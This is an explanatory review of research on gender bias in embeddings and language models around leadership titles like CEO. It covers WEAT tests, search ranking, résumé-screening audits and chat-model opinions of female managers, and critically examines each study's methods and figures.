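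Llama 2 leaned female for every occupation, and construction worker was one of the most female. Web text is unlikely to link construction workers with women, so the reference words are a more likely cause. "Man" and "boy" are used as exclamations more often than "woman" and "girl", which could move them away from the names of jobs. Suppose this shifts every job 0.15 toward the female side. A job with a male lean of 0.05 would then appear to have a female lean of 0.10.

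The order of the occupations is more informative, because such an offset does not affect it. "Boss" is still near the male end in Llama 2, and "manager" is at the male end in OpenAI's model, although most occupations there lean female. But the most female words in Llama 2 ("guidance counselor", "construction worker", "supervisor") are long and the least female are short, so the ranking may partly reflect word length.

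The results also depend on whether the comparison uses "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl". In Cohere's model, lawyer and accountant were closer to "man" than to "woman" but closer to "girl" than to "boy". In AI21's model, manager was closer to the male word in one pair and the female word in the other. Children do not manage companies, so the contexts in which "boy" and "girl" appear may carry little information about adults at work.

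### Job adverts and small chat models

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested two recent text-embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. They used longer reference lists, with eight male and eight female words from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. They also wrote 40 job adverts with help from a chat model. Twenty used agentic words such as "competitive" and "decisive" under titles such as Regional Director, and the other twenty used communal words such as "supportive" under titles such as Patient Care Coordinator.

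In both models, the agentic adverts lay closer to the male words than the communal adverts did, with WEAT effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. For the titles alone, the effect size was 1.42 in Gemma-embedding and 1.45 in Qwen3-embedding. At most about one in 2,000 random reshufflings of the titles gave a gap that large.

This is good evidence that current embeddings still associate men with agentic work. It is weaker evidence about authority, because women do much of the work in patient care and so the composition account predicts the same result. Comparing Regional Director with Regional Assistant would be a better test. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also infer that the communal adverts must be closer to the female words than to the male ones, which a WEAT score cannot show.

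They then asked six small chat models to act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's gender and almost nothing else.

| Average recommendation | Agentic adverts | Communal adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the lower score for women in agentic jobs as a penalty. The difference in scores between agentic and communal adverts was statistically significant for women but not for men. But women scored only 0.13 below men for agentic jobs, and they scored 0.42 above men for communal jobs. Averaged over all 40 adverts, the models rated women slightly higher, at 7.13 against 6.98. The stereotype appears only in the wording's larger effect on women's scores, and the study tested each gender's change separately instead of testing whether the two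 changes differed.

When the researchers showed the models only the job titles, the difference between agentic and communal jobs was not significant for either gender. When they showed only the descriptions, the difference was still significant for women, at 0.69 points. So the titles had a strong male association in the embedding models but no clear effect on the chat models' recommendations. The comparison is limited because the vectors and the recommendations came from different models, but it suggests that a title's vector may not predict a hiring recommendation.

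The stereotype also largely disappeared when the chat models played job seekers. In female roles, they gave similar ratings for interest in agentic jobs (8.35) and communal jobs (8.47). All six models were small, with three to eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models may behave differently.

### When the sentence says the director is a woman

BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, calculates a new vector for a word in each sentence, while a static embedding gives the word one fixed vector. In principle, a nearby word like "she" could therefore cancel the male association of a title like "CEO".

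*Is She Even Relevant?* tests this in Dutch with a small BERT model that the researchers trained from scratch on 508 books. They found a gender direction by training a classifier to separate the vectors of words such as *vader* (father) and *moeder* (mother). Then they wrote sentences such as *De vrouw is een directeur* (the woman is a director) and checked whether the job title's vector fell on the side that matched the person's gender.

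| Person in the sentence | Job title | Vector on the matching side |
|---|---|---|
| Man, in a job held mostly by men | unmarked | 93% |
| Man, in a job held mostly by women | unmarked | 40% |
| Woman, in a job held mostly by women | unmarked | 60% |
| Woman, in a job held mostly by men | unmarked | 9% |
| Woman, in a job held mostly by women | female ending | 97% |
| Woman, in a job held mostly by men | female ending | 83% |

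When a sentence identified someone in a mostly male job as a woman, the vector for a title without a female ending stayed on the male side 91% of the time. Adding a female ending, as in the Dutch *directrice*, usually moved it to the female side. CEO and captain have no such ending in English. The result may not fully apply to them, though, because Dutch titles like *directeur* began as masculine forms and these English titles did not.

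Part of the male lean could come from the zero point of the scores, as in Llama 2. The classifier adds a constant to each score before classifying a vector as male or female, but the researchers' formula for the job titles leaves it out. If that constant is far from zero, omitting it would shift every title's score in the same direction. That shift could not explain why the vectors for men in jobs held mostly by women fell on the female side 60% of the time, so stereotypes about the jobs evidently matter too. The researchers tested only the vectors, not how they would affect a task such as translation.

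### Searching for a CEO

A search engine that uses a text-embedding model turns the query and each document into vectors, then ranks the documents by similarity to the query. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, tested this on biographies of fictional chief executives written by ChatGPT. A search for "ceo" ranked the biographies of white men first, then those of African American men, and those of women last.

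GDELT Project's *Just Who Is A CEO* suggests an explanation other than gender bias in the embedding. In its biographies, ChatGPT described the white men mostly through their record of running large companies, while it wrote that white women "broke the glass ceiling". If the embedding links "ceo" with running a company, the men's biographies would rank higher because of what they describe, even if gender itself made no difference.

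An experiment in the GDELT Project's *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search* removes this problem by using six short passages about a chief executive, each in two versions that differ only in their pronouns. The male version was closer to "ceo" in all six pairs, by 0.010 to 0.023. If the pronouns made no difference, the chance of the male version being closer every time would be only one in 64.

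The pronouns changed similarity to "ceo" by about 0.018 on average, less than the content did. Among the male versions alone, similarity ranged from 0.629 to 0.677. Small differences can still affect which passages rank highest. The top three were all about men, although a passage about a woman had the same score as the third to three decimal places.

The experiment has no comparison query, so it does not show whether male pronouns also bring a passage closer to searches for other jobs. A general male lean is less likely because, in the same model's single-word similarities, "ceo" was closer to "man" (0.659) than to "woman" (0.624), but "nurse" was closer to "woman". Six passages and one model are too few to say how much pronouns affect search in general.

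*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) studied the same kind of ranking in hiring. The study used three text-embedding models to match résumés with job descriptions in nine occupations, including chief executive, and varied the names on the résumés. Men's names had a significant advantage in 52% of the comparisons and women's names in 11%. These percentages match 14 and 3 out of 27 comparisons, which would be one for each model in each occupation. Only three of the 27 would concern chief executives, so the totals mainly describe other jobs.

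Wilson and Caliskan also found that document length and how often a name appears in text affected which résumés the models selected. Some of the difference in selection between men's and women's names could therefore come from how common the names are.

*Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project Based Recruitment*, a project report from Aalborg University, found less bias in rankings when the query was a full job description than when it was only a title. The other words in a description may dilute the title's associations. The report also found that gender could be recovered from anonymised résumés, so deleting names may not be enough to prevent bias.

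### Associations that leak into other sentences

Gendered associations can also influence what a language model writes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested nine models with 124 concepts that people stereotypically link with women or men. The male concepts include "executive" and "corporation". In some prompts, a person of unstated gender engages with the concept, for example by shopping at a flower shop, while in others the person only walks past the shop. The researchers then asked each model for the person's likely gender.

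Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8% when they appeared only in the background. Across all concepts, the shift towards the stereotype in these cases was 73% as large as the shift when the person engaged with the concept. An article that mentions corporations could therefore make a model more likely to assume that an unrelated person in it is a man.

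For four of the models, Chen and colleagues also measured how likely the next word was to be female ("she" or "female") or male ("he" or "male"):

shift = log [P(female word) / P(male word)] after the concept − the same quantity after a neutral sentence

When the concept was only in the background, female concepts produced an average shift of 0.81 to 1.02, depending on the model, which multiplies the odds of a female word by 2.3 to 2.8. Male concepts produced an average shift of −0.08 to −0.55, which multiplies the odds of a male word by only 1.1 to 1.7. The male effect may be somewhat stronger than this, because even neutral concepts moved the models slightly towards female words.

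The researchers had checked their labels against static GloVe vectors, which leaned in the expected direction for all 124 concepts. On average, 119 of those concepts also shifted the four newer models in that direction when they were in the background. The direction of an association in an old embedding therefore predicts its direction in these models well, at least for well-known stereotypes. The averages combine executives with rugby and hardware stores, so they do not show how large the effect is for leadership words.

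### Chat models' opinions of female managers

By contrast, ten chat models leaned towards women when asked directly about managers. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the models to respond to the claim that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and to the opposite claim. Each model gave 720 answers in 12 languages, which the researchers scored from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. They reversed the sign for the claim that favours women, then averaged the two, so a negative average means a lean towards female managers. All ten averages were negative, ranging from −0.18 to −0.51.

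The table shows the results for four of the models, with the original sign restored for the second claim, so negative numbers in the first two columns mean disagreement.

| Model | Men are more effective | Women are more effective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.00 | −0.98 | −0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.82 | −0.89 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.72 | −0.94 | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.17 | −0.80 | −0.18 |

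Nine of the ten models disagreed on average with both the claim that men are better managers and the matching claim about women. They lean towards women only because they disagreed more strongly with the claim about men. Guey and colleagues describe the models as partly endorsing the claim about women, but the totals fit their scoring rule only if those nine models rejected it.

Llama 4 Maverick is the exception, with answers that showed very slight agreement (0.09) that female managers are more effective. The printed total for this model, −0.39, does not match its two parts, which give −0.62.

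For GPT-5.2, the lean is roughly the difference between "strongly disagree" and "disagree". The scoring also counted an answer as strong only if it contained an emphatic word such as "absolutely". The models may therefore be avoiding a familiar stereotype about men and leadership rather than favoring women as managers.

### Hiring decisions that favour women

Résumé experiments are closer to a hiring decision than questions about managers in general. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how often 13 models would accept male and female candidates. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten newer models favoured women, by between 0.18 points for Gemma-4-31B and 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference.

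GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs of candidates and only the woman in 827. With the gap of 1.92 points, these counts imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the man and the woman received the same decision in about 95% of pairs. A preference can therefore be statistically significant and still affect only a small share of decisions.

Other experiments have also found a lean towards women. Guey and colleagues cite Rozado, who found that all 22 models tested favoured candidates with women's names across 70 professions, and An and colleagues, who found higher scores for women in about 361,000 assessments. But *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a man's or woman's name to an unnamed résumé did not shift ratings in a single direction. One DeepSeek model rated a human resources résumé higher only when it had a woman's name, while a Gemini model rated an underqualified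 candidate's résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name.

The direction of measured gender bias can depend on which outcome researchers choose. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. When asked in separate prompts how much the company should pay, most models offered women less, though GPT-4 and Gemini did not. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar, but Mistral's reached 11 cents in consulting.

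These studies average over many occupations, so they do not show how a model would treat candidates for chief executive. Gender bias may depend on the type of job. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* describes an earlier audit of ChatGPT in which gender bias appeared when the job was unusual for the candidate's gender. A model could therefore favour women on average and still disadvantage a woman who applies to lead a company.

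### How vectors and answers can lean in opposite directions

The job-advert experiment shows how this could happen. The chat models gave women slightly higher recommendations overall, but women's scores depended more than men's on whether the wording was agentic or communal. A résumé experiment that averages over many jobs mainly measures the overall difference between men and women. WEAT compares groups of words, so its results can differ from the résumé experiment's without contradicting them.

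Training is another possible explanation. Developers first train a chat model to predict text, which teaches it the associations in that text. They then train it to give answers people find helpful and acceptable. This later training may change how the model answers explicit questions about men and women but leave many of the earlier associations in place.

The race results in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* fit this explanation. Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more, and the only model that favoured men was also the only one that favoured white candidates. The study suggests that the same training process shifted both preferences, but its evidence is a correlation. Testing this would require comparing the same models before and after the later training.

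*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models avoid openly biased statements after safety training but still produce stereotyped results on tasks that resemble the Implicit Association Test. When models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, this implicit bias fell by up to 91% in some settings, though the reduction varied between models and types of bias. A hiring tool's behaviour could therefore change when its developer turns step-by-step reasoning on or off.

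*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) counted the reasoning tokens that models used on each task as a stand-in for reaction time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more tokens when a task required pairings that went against common associations. A model could therefore give an unbiased answer even though the stereotype affected how much reasoning it used.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* also reports that the pattern was reversed or inconsistent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because the model's safety mechanisms flagged or rejected sensitive associations. This suggests that safety training can affect how models respond to indirect tests as well as direct questions.

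Gender associations may be easiest to see when a task doesn't mention gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* analyses experiments in which people and language models named the three concepts that came to mind after a cue. Both people and models gave responses with a stronger male association when the cue was more abstract. A model that answers carefully when a prompt compares male and female managers may still follow such associations when it completes an ordinary sentence about business.

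These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for leadership titles is indirect. A better test would be to measure how strongly a chat model internally associates "CEO" with men, then have the same model assess equally qualified men and women for the job. Repeating this before and after safety training would show whether the association had weakened or only the model's answers had changed.

### Demonstrated and inferred harm

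Experiments have shown that changing a name or pronoun can change a model's ranking or recommendation, but not that the male association of a leadership title has kept a real applicant from getting a job. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe their résumé test as a simulation. GDELT's experiment shows that pronouns affected the order of search results, but not that anyone overlooked a female chief executive as a result.

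The best-known case from a real company is a hiring tool that Amazon developed and later scrapped. Rakivnenko and colleagues recount that Amazon trained the tool on data about successful applicants, most of whom were men, and that it then marked down applications that mentioned, for example, an all-women's choir. This is evidence that an automated system can learn gender bias from past hiring, but the tool's bias may not have come from the vectors for job titles.

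People who review a biased ranking may not correct it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI system. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was moderately biased. The experiment tested racial bias, so gender bias could have a different effect.

A company that uses both kinds of model could also treat women differently at different stages. Suppose a text-embedding model selects 50 of 1,000 résumés for a chief executive post, and a chat model then scores those 50. If the embedding model ranks women lower, a preference for women in the chat model cannot help those who missed the shortlist. A company that tested only the chat model could conclude that women had an advantage, which is a reason to test the whole hiring process.

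The size of the harm also depends on how selective the process is. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another group's. The largest gap in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* was 5.80 points in favour of women. If a model accepted 20% of men and 25.8% of women, the ratio would be about 78%, which fails this test. If it accepted 50% of men and 55.8% of women, the ratio would be about 90%, which passes.
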